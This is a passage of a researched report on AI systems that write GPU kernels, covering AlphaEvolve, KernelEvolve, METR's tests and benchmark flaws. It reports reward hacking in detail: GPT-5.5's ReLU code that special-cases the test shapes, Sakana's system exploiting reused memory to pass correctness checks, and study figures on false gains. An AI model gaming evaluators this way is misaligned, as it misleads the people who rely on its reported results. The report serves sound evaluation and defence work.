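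A program is also easier to inspect than a trained network. Google chose a short function written by AlphaEvolve, rather than a deep reinforcement learning approach, to assign jobs to machines in its data centres. Novikov and colleagues report that the function performed better and that engineers could read it, debug it and predict its behaviour.

Developers can still use the results of search to train models. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), a post about the company's search system of the same name, explains that each search records the model's reasoning, code changes and measured results. Meta uses these records to train smaller models by reinforcement learning, with kernel speed as the reward. It reports that the trained models need fewer search steps to find good kernels and that their searches produce better records for the next round. Novikov and colleagues call it a natural next step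 to train future base models on what AlphaEvolve achieves.

Meta's system also writes short notes on what worked and retrieves them in later searches, so it can get better at writing kernels without changes to any model's weights.

### Two kernels at Google

AlphaEvolve's best-known kernel result concerns tiling in a matrix multiplication used to train Gemini, Google's family of language models. The kernel runs on tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and the other operations fused into the kernel. Engineers can time many tile sizes for each new shape, but this interrupts research. They can instead write a heuristic, a function that takes the shapes and immediately returns a tile size.

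Google's experts had already written a heuristic for choosing the kernel's tiles. AlphaEvolve rewrote the heuristic but not the kernel's arithmetic, so a bad choice of tile could slow the kernel but not make its results incorrect. Novikov and colleagues collected realistic matrix shapes from the kernel's users. They guided the search by timing each candidate on real TPUs with half of the shapes, then used the other half to check that the heuristic also worked on shapes it had not been tuned for.

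The new heuristic made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the experts' version, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 percent. These figures are consistent if the kernel had accounted for about 5 percent of training time. Google put the heuristic into production. Novikov and colleagues report that the search took days, while earlier work of this kind took several months of engineering. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts the earlier effort at weeks.

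The other kernel was an implementation of FlashAttention, running on GPUs in a transformer that Google uses for large-scale inference. AlphaEvolve directly edited one of the several intermediate forms that Google's compiler, XLA, produces while translating a program into machine instructions. People seldom edit this code, and the compiler had already optimized it heavily.

Since these edits could break the calculation, the evaluator compared every version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The kernel became 32 percent faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15 percent faster. Google DeepMind's announcement gives the kernel's gain as "up to" 32.5 percent. Both accounts describe the benefits as potential or future, and neither reports that Google deployed the faster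 kernel.

The FlashAttention result also covers only one configuration of one model, whereas the tiling heuristic had to work across many shapes. Google measured both gains itself, but against code that experts or a mature compiler had already tuned, which is much harder to beat than PyTorch run as written.

AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. This is separate from the kernel results, which kept the mathematical operations the same.

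### AlphaEvolve as a product

Google has since widened its use of AlphaEvolve but has published little more about kernels. In *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for customers in December 2025 and repeated the figures of 23 and 1 percent. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the system a core component of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing the next TPUs, but gave no new figure for Gemini's kernels.

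It did report results from customers. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers, and Schrödinger, which makes software for drug discovery, made training and inference about four times as fast for its models of molecular forces. These are not necessarily kernel speed-ups. Klarna's engineers describe "deep architectural rewrites", so their search may have changed the model itself as well as the code that runs it.

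All Google Cloud customers have been able to use AlphaEvolve since July 2026. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain that the customer supplies a starting program and an evaluator. Google's service sends candidate programs to the customer, who runs and scores them on any machine and returns the scores. Klarna went through nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks.

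Because the evaluator can run anywhere, a search can target chips that Google doesn't own. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used the service to optimize kernels for the AMD GPUs in its Frontier supercomputer. The laboratory calls the work an encouraging first step but gives no figure for the speed-up.

### KernelEvolve at Meta

Meta's problem is the number of kernels it needs. The company often has more than 1,500 models ranking advertisements, and they run on NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and MTIA, Meta's own AI chip. They use over 200 operations just to prepare data. The KernelEvolve Team (2025) estimates in *KernelEvolve* that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimize a kernel for one type of chip.

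If a chip lacks a kernel for even one of these operations, Meta may have to run that step on separate CPU servers. This adds 10 to 20 milliseconds to a request that has to finish within 100. Even an adequate kernel can therefore be valuable if it lets the whole model run on one chip.

KernelEvolve arranges its attempts as a tree, in which each kernel branches into the revisions made from it. A kernel's score is its speed-up over the reference compiled with torch.compile, or zero if it fails to run or gives wrong results. The system can choose which kernel to revise in several ways, including an evolutionary method and Monte Carlo tree search. In its usual form, Monte Carlo tree search gives each branch a priority:

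priority = average score + c · √(ln N / n)

N is the number of attempts so far, n is the number made on this branch, and c sets how strongly the search favours branches it has rarely tried. Suppose one branch has an average score of 1.6 after 20 attempts and another has 1.3 after 2. With c at 0.5, their priorities are 1.80 and 1.92, so the search tries the lower-scoring branch next. If that branch keeps scoring poorly, its priority falls and the search returns to the other one.

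Along with a score, the language model receives profiler data on why a kernel is slow and retrieved documents that suit the problem, such as a guide to the chip's memory when the kernel is memory-bound. The model that writes the kernels is either an outside one, such as Claude 4.5 or GPT-5, or one of Meta's own.

Retrieval matters most for MTIA, because Meta keeps the chip's documentation private and no public model has learned to program it. Meta's engineers put the manuals into KernelEvolve's library, and the models write MTIA kernels using what the system retrieves.

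Meta reports that, in production, KernelEvolve raised the inference throughput of Andromeda, an advertising model, by more than 60 percent on NVIDIA GPUs, so Meta could serve the same requests with at least 37 percent fewer GPUs. This was a demanding comparison because Andromeda already used torch.compile and NVIDIA's own libraries. Meta also reports that KernelEvolve raised the training throughput of another advertising model by more than 25 percent on MTIA.

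Both gains are far larger than the 1 percent that Google saved in training Gemini. Google improved the tiling of one kernel that experts had already worked on, whereas Meta optimized whole models with many unusual operations, in one case on a new chip. Meta has not published enough detail about the two models for outsiders to check its figures.

The results for individual kernels vary much more, with speed-ups of 1.25x to 17x over PyTorch baselines in production uses. Basic operations often had little room for improvement. The search raised the speed-up for computing cosines from 2.8x after ten independent drafts to 3.05x after 40 further steps with feedback. For addition, the figure rose only from 0.64x to 0.70x, so the best kernel was still slower than the compiler's.

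One kernel shows how narrowly a search can fit its target. The KernelEvolve Team ran 300 search steps on a one-dimensional convolution, an operation that slides a small filter along a sequence. PyTorch's ordinary version launched five kernels, several of them only to rearrange data, and the search found a version with two. The team compared it with the ordinary version and with a common workaround that treats the sequence as a two-dimensional image:

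| Input shape (batch × input channels × output channels × length) | Number format | Speed-up over ordinary version | Speed-up over workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 × 96 × 96 × 200 (used in production) | 16-bit | 2.30x | 1.62x |
| 2,048 × 96 × 96 × 200 (used in production) | 32-bit | 1.73x | 1.30x |
| 32 × 64 × 64 × 512 (chosen at random) | 16-bit | 2.19x | 1.41x |
| 32 × 256 × 256 × 1,024 (chosen at random) | 16-bit | 1.32x | 0.91x |
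| 64 × 768 × 768 × 1,024 (chosen at random) | 16-bit | 0.63x | 0.49x |

On the largest random shape, the new kernel took twice as long as the workaround. This doesn't hurt Meta as long as it uses the kernel only for the shapes the kernel was made for. But a company with different shapes would gain little from copying the kernel and would have to run its own search.

KernelEvolve also produced correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench tasks. The KernelEvolve Team presents this as a test of correctness. Meta added in a later post that every kernel was faster than its PyTorch reference.

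### What METR got out of older models

The same model can look weak or strong depending on the search around it. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, showed this in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (February 2025), using models that are now long out of date. It tested them on a modified KernelBench, which left out 45 of the original 250 tasks, mostly because a program could pass them without doing the real work, and added 14 harder ones based on then-recent models such as DeepSeek-V3.

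METR's software, KernelAgent, ran eight attempts at a time. Whenever one finished, the software picked a starting point for the next from the finished attempts and the original code, based on their speed-ups. Most models got 300 attempts per task, and they could consult documentation for Triton and CUDA.

The original KernelBench agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Taking the best kernel from any of them for each task gave an average speed-up of 1.05x over the PyTorch reference. With KernelAgent, the same three models reached 1.81x. OpenAI's newer o3-mini reached 1.81x by itself, and taking the best kernel from all the models gave 2.01x.

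METR attributes the improvement mainly to the agent software and better prompts, so search explains only part of it. METR also spent up to $35, compared with about $1 for the original benchmark. Results were still improving after 200 to 300 attempts, so a larger budget would probably have improved them further.

METR's averages somewhat overstate the models' performance. If every attempt was slower than the reference, METR counted the reference itself, so no task could score below 1x. An engineer would also keep the old code in that case. But averages that count failures as zero, such as Kevin's, come out much lower.

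METR did not conclude that these models could replace kernel engineers. The reference code was plain PyTorch, which is easy to beat, and the agents failed when METR asked them to adapt FlashAttention 2 to new constraints. METR estimated that a leading lab spends about five engineer-years optimizing inference for each new model architecture. Still, anyone who judged these models by their original KernelBench scores would have badly underestimated what they could do.

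### What a rule on training would not reach

A rule that covers only training leaves search open, because a model trained without kernel tasks can still write code.

The software for such searches is also easy to get. METR withheld KernelAgent's source code because it was concerned about proliferation. Within a year, *CodeEvolve* (2025) presented an open-source evolutionary system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine algorithm problems and performed well in tests with openly available models. Google now sells AlphaEvolve.

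Supporters of exclusion can reply that a search works only as well as the model behind it. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did worse with a single small model, but they tested this on a mathematical problem, not on kernels. METR has more direct evidence. It trained GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best kernels from its searches and tested the model on the 14 new tasks. The training closed almost all of the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini.

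That result supports the reply, because it suggests that a model without kernel training would find slower kernels. But it also suggests that this disadvantage may not last. OpenAI released o3-mini less than a year after GPT-4o, so on those few tasks, less than a year of general progress matched the gain from kernel training. The comparison is uncertain because o3-mini may also have trained on kernel tasks.

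Search can also make up for a weaker model with more attempts. If a model writes a sufficiently fast kernel with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds is 99.8 percent. If excluding kernel optimization from training cut the rate per attempt to 0.2 percent, that chance would fall to 45 percent. Ten times as many attempts would restore it, so search would need more compute but would still work. If the rate fell to almost zero, no realistic number of attempts would be enough.

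Meta's experience with MTIA is some evidence against such a steep fall, since models wrote working kernels for the chip even though it wasn't in their training data. But that data probably included plenty of Triton code and many kernels for other chips. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with kernel tasks and one without, and run the same search with both. Google, Meta and METR don't report such an experiment.

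## When a reported speed-up is real

Training and search both favour whatever the evaluator scores highly, so a flaw in the evaluator can produce impressive results by itself. A speed-up is real only if the kernel gives the right output on inputs it wasn't tested on, the timer covers all of the kernel's work, and the baseline is code that someone would otherwise run.

### How a speed-up can be false

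An environment compares a kernel with its reference on only a few inputs, and these may share a property that makes a shortcut work. KernelBench's standard tests use random numbers between 0 and 1. One task is to apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to a table of 4,096 by 393,216 numbers. Since the test table has no negative numbers, a kernel that returns it unchanged gives the right answer.

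Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *KernelBench-Verified* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had written ReLU code that returns the input table unchanged if it has the exact dimensions KernelBench tests. The code passed KernelBench's checks with a speed-up of 374x. It runs a proper ReLU kernel on tables of any other size, so a test with different sizes would not have exposed the shortcut.

Simple arithmetic rules out the reported 374-fold speed-up. The table occupies 6.4 GB, and the NVIDIA H200 used in the test moves at most 4.8 terabytes per second, so reading the table and writing a result of the same size takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. A real ReLU kernel could be 374 times as fast as PyTorch only if PyTorch took at least about a second.

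Zhang and colleagues call this deliberate reward hacking because the conditions in the code match the test so precisely. The code checks only the table's size, so it would give a wrong answer for a table of that size with negative numbers, even though the shortcut is arguably correct for the test inputs described in GPT-5.5's prompt.

Other kernels fail on new inputs because of ordinary bugs. Normalizing a group of numbers requires computing their variance. A quick way to do this is to subtract the square of the mean from the mean of the squares, which takes only one pass over the data. For the numbers 10,000 and 10,001, the variance is 0.25. The mean of the squares is 100,010,000.5 and the square of the mean is 100,010,000.25. At that size, the 32-bit format can hold only multiples of 8, so both values round to 100,010,000 and the computed variance is zero.

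GPT-5.5 used this formula in one of its fused kernels. The kernel's error stayed below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but rose to 0.236 when Zhang and colleagues multiplied those inputs by three. Computing the mean first and then averaging the squared distances from it avoids the problem, but takes another pass over the data.

Timing can go wrong because the CPU launches a kernel and continues without waiting for it to finish. A timer that doesn't account for this measures the launch instead of the kernel. A GPU also keeps work in separate queues, which CUDA calls streams, and timing only one stream misses the work in the others. METR discarded 17 solutions that used streams because its software couldn't time them, though some may have been good kernels.

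A speed-up can also pass every correctness and timing test and still mean little when the baseline does pointless work. Zhang and colleagues found three KernelBench tasks whose reference always outputs zero. In one, the program reduces each row to its largest number and then subtracts the mean of that single number, which always gives zero. A kernel that just returns zeros is correct for every input, and its speed-up is between 30x and 200x. The team dropped all three tasks.

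### Why the baseline decides the number

Anthropic's internal tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview produced speed-ups of 399x on a kernel task and 52x on a small training program. These figures depend heavily on how slow the starting code was. If a program uses a fraction u of the hardware's limiting resource, such as memory bandwidth, then a rewrite that does the same work can gain at most

maximum speed-up = 1 / u

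A 399x speed-up is possible only if the starting code used at most 0.25 percent of what the hardware could deliver, or did a great deal of unnecessary work. For a 52x speed-up, the limit is 1.9 percent.

Such tests are still useful for comparing models. If each model starts from the same code, the one with the higher score found more of the available improvements. But a score of 399x doesn't measure how much the model could speed up a kernel that an expert has already tuned, and a model that scores 399x on kernels and 52x on training code is not necessarily better at kernels.

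The right baseline also depends on who will use the kernel. A researcher trying out a new layer would probably run the PyTorch code as written, so that is a fair comparison. For a company that serves millions of customers, the fair comparison is the tuned kernel it already runs.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025, the Japanese start-up Sakana AI presented a system that writes kernels by evolutionary search. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, describe four stages:

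1. A language model rewrites a PyTorch program as a plain function that lists all of its parameters.
2. A model translates the function into CUDA. If the code fails to compile or gives wrong results, the system summarizes the error and the model tries again.
3. Several models propose faster versions, four at a time. They see up to five earlier kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, along with data from a profiler.
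4. The system stores the best kernels in an archive and retrieves related ones as examples for new tasks.

A Sakana kernel cost about $15 in model fees and took less than two hours to generate. Sakana said that its kernels often ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations. Halfacree (2025) reports in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that the largest gains came from narrow tasks, such as 57x for multiplication by a diagonal matrix. By Sakana's own count, the median speed-up over all 250 KernelBench tasks was only 1.34x, and 64 of the tasks did not reach PyTorch's speed.

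Sakana published its kernels, so outsiders could run them. Twitter user @main_horse tested some and found that Sakana's system had exploited a flaw in how the evaluator used memory. One kernel had reused memory that still held earlier results, and outsiders who timed it properly measured a slowdown instead of a speed-up.

The flaw comes from how PyTorch manages memory. A program that needs space for its output can call torch.empty, which reserves a block without clearing it. If the evaluator has just run the reference and released some of its memory, the new kernel may receive a block that still contains the right answer. The kernel can then pass the comparison while writing little or nothing, and it appears extremely fast because it does almost no work.

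Sakana responded on 22 February in a statement preserved on a notes page titled *AI CUDA Engineer*. The company acknowledged that the memory exploit had let the system avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases", which the revised paper puts at "a small percentage of cases". Sakana also disclosed that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, apologized to its readers, and promised to revise its results.

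In a post dated 14 February, six days before Sakana's paper, METR reported catching a flaw similar to Sakana's. It had removed a kernel that was "way too fast" and gave reused memory as the probable cause. Halfacree reports that Sakana had also thrown out some early results because the system had reused output from an earlier PyTorch run, so the company knew about this kind of failure but did not eliminate it. Both cases are evidence against one commenter's defence of Sakana, quoted on the notes page, that nobody could have detected such a flaw except in hindsight.

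David Ha, Sakana's chief executive, later said preliminary results showed gains closer to 10 to 100 percent, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which relays a Nikkei Asia report. That corresponds to speed-ups of 1.1x to 2x.

Clark described the cheating in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 401* but still expected AI-driven optimization to produce at least one widely used CUDA kernel by the end of 2025. He also expected the gains to compound, because better models would write better kernels, which would make the next models cheaper to train.

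### Sakana's stricter benchmark

Sakana has since replaced its announcement with a page on *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. In the paper, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ask how much of the reported gains came from flaws in KernelBench. They ran a new version of their search on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels and got an average speed-up of 3.13x.

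They then removed tasks whose outputs were close to zero, hardly varied or hardly depended on the input. They also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find reference implementations that did unnecessary work. These filters removed 19 tasks from Level 1 and about two-thirds of Level 2. The average speed-up on the remaining tasks was 1.49x, so most of the apparent improvement had come from tasks that are poor tests of skill. The 1.49x figure is not a corrected score for the full benchmark, because the filters may also have removed tasks with some genuine gains.

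The tasks they removed included the diagonal matrix multiplication from Sakana's first announcement. A diagonal matrix is zero everywhere except along its diagonal, so multiplying by it only scales each row by one number. The reference performs a full matrix multiplication anyway, which for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes 69 billion multiplications instead of 17 million. The new search's kernel does the smaller calculation and gets a 51x speed-up. Its answer is correct, but a programmer could get most of the gain by changing one line of PyTorch.

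Another kernel reached a 124x speed-up on a task that applies softmax to a single number. Softmax makes its outputs add up to 1, so a single number always becomes 1, whatever the earlier steps produced. The kernel uses 1 as the answer. It still contains code for the slow earlier convolution but never uses the result, and compilers normally delete such code.

Lange and colleagues built robust-kbench to close these loopholes. It tests each kernel with several sets of weights and input sizes, and times it in more than one way. Its tasks come from real networks, including parts of the language model Llama, and some cover the backward calculations needed for training. On this benchmark, the search achieved speed-ups of up to 2.5x over PyTorch run as written, with smaller gains on backward calculations.

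Even these kernels' speed-ups depended partly on the input size used for tuning. Lange and colleagues tuned each kernel for speed on a single size and then timed it on others. Two simple kernels lost performance on the new sizes, while a larger one, for a block of the image classifier ResNet, kept its advantage.

### Seven models against a stronger baseline

KernelBench's usual baseline doesn't use TF32, a mode available on NVIDIA's data-centre chips since the A100. TF32 rounds 32-bit inputs slightly so that the chip can multiply them on its tensor cores, which are built to multiply small blocks of matrices. This can make large matrix multiplications up to eight times as fast, and a PyTorch user can turn it on with one line of code. A kernel that does little more than use the tensor cores can therefore look like a major advance when compared with this baseline.

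Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Meta, enabled TF32 in the baseline. They also tested each kernel on the original input, the input multiplied by 3, the input multiplied by 0.01, and the input with its signs reversed. They counted a kernel as incorrect if it failed on any of these. They kept the input sizes fixed because tuning a kernel for a known size is normal engineering.

In a May 2026 evaluation, seven models each gave five answers to a single prompt for each task, and only the fastest correct answer counted. GPT-5.5's geometric mean speed-up was 1.43x under the original KernelBench rules but fell to 0.88x with a new baseline and hidden inputs.

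| Model | Correct | Faster than PyTorch | Speed-up, all levels | Speed-up, Level 2 | Speed-up, Level 2, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 53.0% | 0.88x | 0.85x | 1.63x |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.7% | 51.4% | 0.80x | 0.73x | 1.24x |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.9% | 39.7% | 0.61x | 0.57x | 1.08x |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 42.1% | 0.60x | 0.62x | 0.98x |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.3% | 40.5% | 0.57x | 0.60x | 0.81x |
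| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 42.9% | 0.48x | 0.65x | 1.19x |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.5% | 40.9% | 0.47x | 0.62x | 1.10x |

Most of GPT-5.5's drop came from the baseline. On Level 2, turning on TF32 in the baseline cut the model's speed-up from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the hidden inputs then lowered it only slightly, to 0.85x. Shortcuts mattered more on the single operations of Level 1, where the hidden inputs alone cut the speed-up from 1.37x to 1.17x.

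The stronger baseline is somewhat unfair to the models. A kernel that multiplies matrices at full 32-bit precision is compared with a baseline that rounds its inputs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this penalizes models that rely on NVIDIA's matrix library. On one Level 2 task, GPT-5.5 fused the four operations that follow a matrix multiplication, but its program ran at only 0.21x the baseline's speed. Fusion is unlikely to make a program five times slower, so a difference in precision is the more likely cause.

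The last column of the table supports this. It shows results in BF16, a 16-bit format that uses the tensor cores by default, which makes the comparison between the kernels and the baseline fairer. Five of the seven models beat PyTorch on Level 2, and GPT-5.5's speed-up on the task with the four fused operations rose from 0.21x to 1.70x. But fewer of the kernels were correct. GPT-5.5's share of correct kernels on Level 2 fell from 99.0 to 84.5 percent.

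A model's kernels can be useful even when its average speed-up is below 1x. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53 percent of tasks, and an engineer would use those kernels and keep PyTorch for the rest. Under METR's scoring rule, which counts any result below 1x as 1x, GPT-5.5's average on the same tasks would be above 1x. However, the baseline was PyTorch run as written, and Zhang and colleagues expect that torch.compile would have been harder to beat on Levels 2 and 3.

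A faster kernel can also use more memory, which may force a company to serve fewer requests at once or prevent a large model from fitting on the GPU. Among GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28 percent raised peak memory use. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a program that stored rearranged copies of a network's weights to save time later. NVIDIA's library already handled the rearrangement efficiently, so the program used 1.81 times as much memory and ran at about a quarter of PyTorch's speed.

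These results do not refute the claims for trained agents such as CUDA Agent. The seven models answered from a single prompt and could not compile their code, time it or revise it. CUDA Agent had special training and could do all three over as many as 200 turns. Zhang and colleagues cite it as evidence that feedback improves kernels, but did not test it. CUDA Agent's reported 2.11x speed-up over torch.compile needs a separate check with hidden inputs and TF32.

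### More attempts, more false gains

Agents that revise their work have more chances to write good kernels, but also more chances to find flaws in the evaluator. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (ICLR 2026) tested three frontier models in five agent set-ups, comparing the scores agents could see with their scores on hidden tasks. In 73.8 percent of the KernelBench optimizations, the visible score improved but the hidden one did not. The same happened in 46.8 percent of optimizations on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems.

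This measure could also count an agent as a reward hacker when it honestly tunes a kernel for the visible cases and the tuning doesn't help on the hidden ones. Meta's convolution kernel, which was fast on its production sizes and slow on others, might be counted this way. The 73.8 percent is therefore better read as the share of false gains than as the share of attempts to deceive.

The share of false gains grew with the length of the search, from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100. This can happen even if the model is no more likely to cheat on any one attempt. If each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of finding a shortcut, the chance of finding at least one is about 5 percent after 10 attempts and 78 percent after 300. A shortcut usually looks faster than any legitimate kernel, so a search that keeps the fastest candidate will select it. Extra attempts can therefore make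 up for a weaker model only if the evaluator still catches shortcuts as the number of attempts grows.

The study also tested retrospection, in which the agent criticizes its own work, either at random moments or after a sudden jump in its score. This reduced reward hacking on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. It had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench and made the problem worse in some settings, so it cannot replace a better evaluator.

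Even good checks catch only certain faults. The start-up Wafer found a kernel that requested more shared memory than the chip allowed. On an older version of AMD's software, the request failed without an error message, and the kernel read whatever happened to be in memory. Wafer caught this by running the kernel repeatedly and requiring the outputs to match bit for bit. This check would also reject some correct kernels, because rounding can differ slightly between runs when threads add numbers in a varying order.

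Lange and colleagues had three specialized language-model checkers read each kernel before it ran, looking for compilation, memory and numerical errors. The checkers judged between 73 and 82 percent of kernels correctly. On forward calculations, they raised the share of valid kernels among those that reached the GPU from 55–70 percent to 80–85 percent. This saves GPU time, but the checkers make too many mistakes to certify a kernel on their own.

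Zhang and colleagues instead used language models as a final check. After the hidden tests, 453 kernels still appeared faster than PyTorch. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both flagged six of them, and human reviewers confirmed four as reward hacks. The true number may be higher, since the reviewers looked only at kernels that both models had flagged. When the team removed the description of the test inputs from the prompts and had models rewrite the four kernels, the hacks disappeared.

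In training, trivial solutions cause as much trouble as outright cheating. The lazy optimization that Liu and colleagues found in Dr. Kernel produced correct kernels, so testing on hidden inputs would not have caught it. Rewarding the model for the share of GPU time spent in its own kernels helped.

### What false scores do in training

In a search, a false speed-up produces one bad kernel, which an engineer can throw away. In reinforcement learning, it changes the model. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the ReLU task. Three are honest kernels with speed-ups of 0.9x, 1.0x and 1.1x, and the fourth returns its input and scores 374x. The table shows the scores that GRPO would assign if a correct kernel earned 0.3 plus its speed-up, as in Kevin, first without a limit and then with speed-ups capped at 3x:

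| Attempt | Measured speed-up | GRPO score, no cap | GRPO score, 3x cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest kernel | 0.9x | −0.578 | −0.69 |
| Honest kernel | 1.0x | −0.577 | −0.58 |
| Honest kernel | 1.1x | −0.577 | −0.46 |
| Returns its input | 374x | 1.73 | 1.73 |

Without a cap, the shortcut makes the differences between the legitimate kernels negligible in the training signal, so the model learns almost nothing about which is better. The cap restores those differences, but training still makes all three legitimate kernels less likely and reinforces the shortcut as strongly as before. Only a check that rejects the shortcut prevents the model from learning it.

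False results can also spread through training data. Sakana released an archive of about 30,000 kernels, described more than 17,000 of them as verified, and suggested using the archive to train other models. A developer who trained a model to imitate kernels that had passed verification by exploiting the memory flaw would have taught it the exploit, even if the developer's own evaluator was sound.

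A model that learns to exploit a flawed kernel evaluator may also cheat on other tasks, because reinforcement learning changes weights that the model uses for other work. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on unintended solutions. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, found explicit cases in two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. This shows that reward hacking occurs outside kernel work, but not that kernel training causes it. A direct test would train one model with a flawed kernel evaluator and another with a sound one, then compare how often each cheats on unrelated tasks.

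Inflated scores also mislead anyone judging how dangerous a model's kernel skills are. A regulator who believed that AI could make common operations 10 to 100 times as fast would expect the cost of training to fall drastically. The later estimate of 1.1x to 2x implies a much smaller effect, even before allowing for the parts of training that the new kernels don't affect. It is just as easy to underestimate a model's skills, as METR's searches with older models showed.

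## How much faster kernels speed up AI development

### The time-saved formula

Even a correctly measured speed-up shortens only the kernel's own part of a training run. If the kernel takes a fraction f of the total time and has a speed-up of s, the fraction of the total time saved is

time saved = f · (1 − 1/s)

This is a version of Amdahl's law, a standard rule in computing. If a kernel takes 20 percent of the run time, making it twice as fast saves 10 percent of the run time. Making it infinitely fast would save 20 percent, the kernel's entire share.

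Google's tiling result is a real example, in which making a kernel 1.23x faster saved 1 percent of the total time. That speed-up cut the kernel's own time by 18.7 percent (1 − 1/1.23 = 0.187), so the kernel must have taken about 5.3 percent of the total (0.01 / 0.187). Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have saved only about 5.3 percent. The true share is uncertain because Google rounded its figures. A saving between 0.5 and 1.5 percent would put it between 2.7 and 8 percent.

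A training run uses many kernels. If a search achieved a 1.23x speedup on kernels that together took 70 percent of its time, the run would be 13 percent shorter. Google has published no such result, and some of the other kernels may already be closer to the hardware's limits.

### Larger gains in mixture-of-experts models

The largest reported gains come from mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The experts are on different GPUs, so tokens have to be sent between GPUs and back. The number of tokens sent to each expert changes at every step. In many systems the CPU collects these counts before it launches the next kernels, and the GPU may have to wait.

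NVIDIA's *Boosting MoE Training Throughput with Advanced Fusion Kernels* describes kernels that fuse the experts' matrix multiplications with the steps that follow them, including converting numbers to a more compact format. The kernels also keep the token counts in GPU memory, so the CPU doesn't have to intervene. In internal tests, the kernels raised end-to-end training speed by up to 8 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and up to 93 percent for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model. NVIDIA calls them custom-built and doesn't mention using AI to write them.

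Faster kernels alone cannot explain the 93 percent gain. Compared with unfused code, the new kernels were up to 1.3 times as fast in the forward pass and up to 2.1 times as fast in the backward pass, which usually takes about twice as long as the forward pass. Even if these kernels had taken up all of the training time, the run would have been only about 1.74 times as fast. NVIDIA attributes the larger gain partly to removing CPU waits, which lets the CPU launch a whole training step at once. The GPT-OSS set-up probably wasted a lot of time before the change, and a lab without that waste would gain less.

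Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains its own model, Composer. *Mixture-of-Kittens*, by Sul, Brown and colleagues, describes a single kernel that does all the communication and computation in Composer's mixture-of-experts layers. It runs on racks of 72 linked NVIDIA GPUs. Some of each GPU's multiprocessors fetch tokens while the others compute on those that have already arrived.

Much of the gain depends on how many tokens a chip fetches at a time. Small batches give its matrix units too little work, and large ones leave them idle until the first batch arrives. In one test, the forward pass took 5.98 milliseconds with batches of 512 tokens, 3.43 with 2,560 and 3.47 with 4,096. Transfer direction also affects speed. When other GPUs push tokens to a chip, it may need completion signals from as many as 71 of them before it can start. Having the chip pull the tokens itself, so that it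 can detect when they arrive, cut the signalling delay from 103 to 18 microseconds.

In production training on 512 GPUs, throughput rose 41 percent, from 760.9 to 1,070.2 tokens per second per GPU. The baseline was Cursor's own earlier system, which already used custom kernels for the computation and was therefore harder to beat than plain PyTorch. This gain shortens a training run by 29 percent, so the old MoE layer must have taken at least 29 percent of the time. Sul and colleagues put its share at more than half for some workloads. If the share was exactly half, the layer's own speed-up would be about 2.4x.

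An earlier rewrite by Cursor also fits the formula. It made the MoE layer 3.5 times as fast and training 1.5 times as fast on Blackwell chips, which implies that the layer had taken about 47 percent of training time. Cursor also reports a 2x gain over its original set-up on the older Hopper chips, but that figure includes the gain from newer hardware.

| Result | Who wrote the code | Baseline | Throughput gain | Time saved |
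|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | AlphaEvolve rewrote the tiling heuristic | Experts' heuristic | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | NVIDIA, no AI mentioned | Unfused kernels | Up to 8% | Up to 7% |
| GPT-OSS | NVIDIA, no AI mentioned | Unfused kernels | Up to 93% | Up to 48% |
| Composer, earlier rewrite | Cursor | Cursor's previous MoE layer | 50% | 33% |
| Composer, Mixture-of-Kittens | Small Cursor team with AI agents | Cursor's previous system | 41% | 29% |

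Each company tested its own code. The table shows that kernel work can shorten training a great deal, but only the Gemini result isolates what an AI system contributed. Cursor's team chose the design and used agents to help implement it, and nobody has measured what the team would have achieved without the agents.

### What a gain is worth in time

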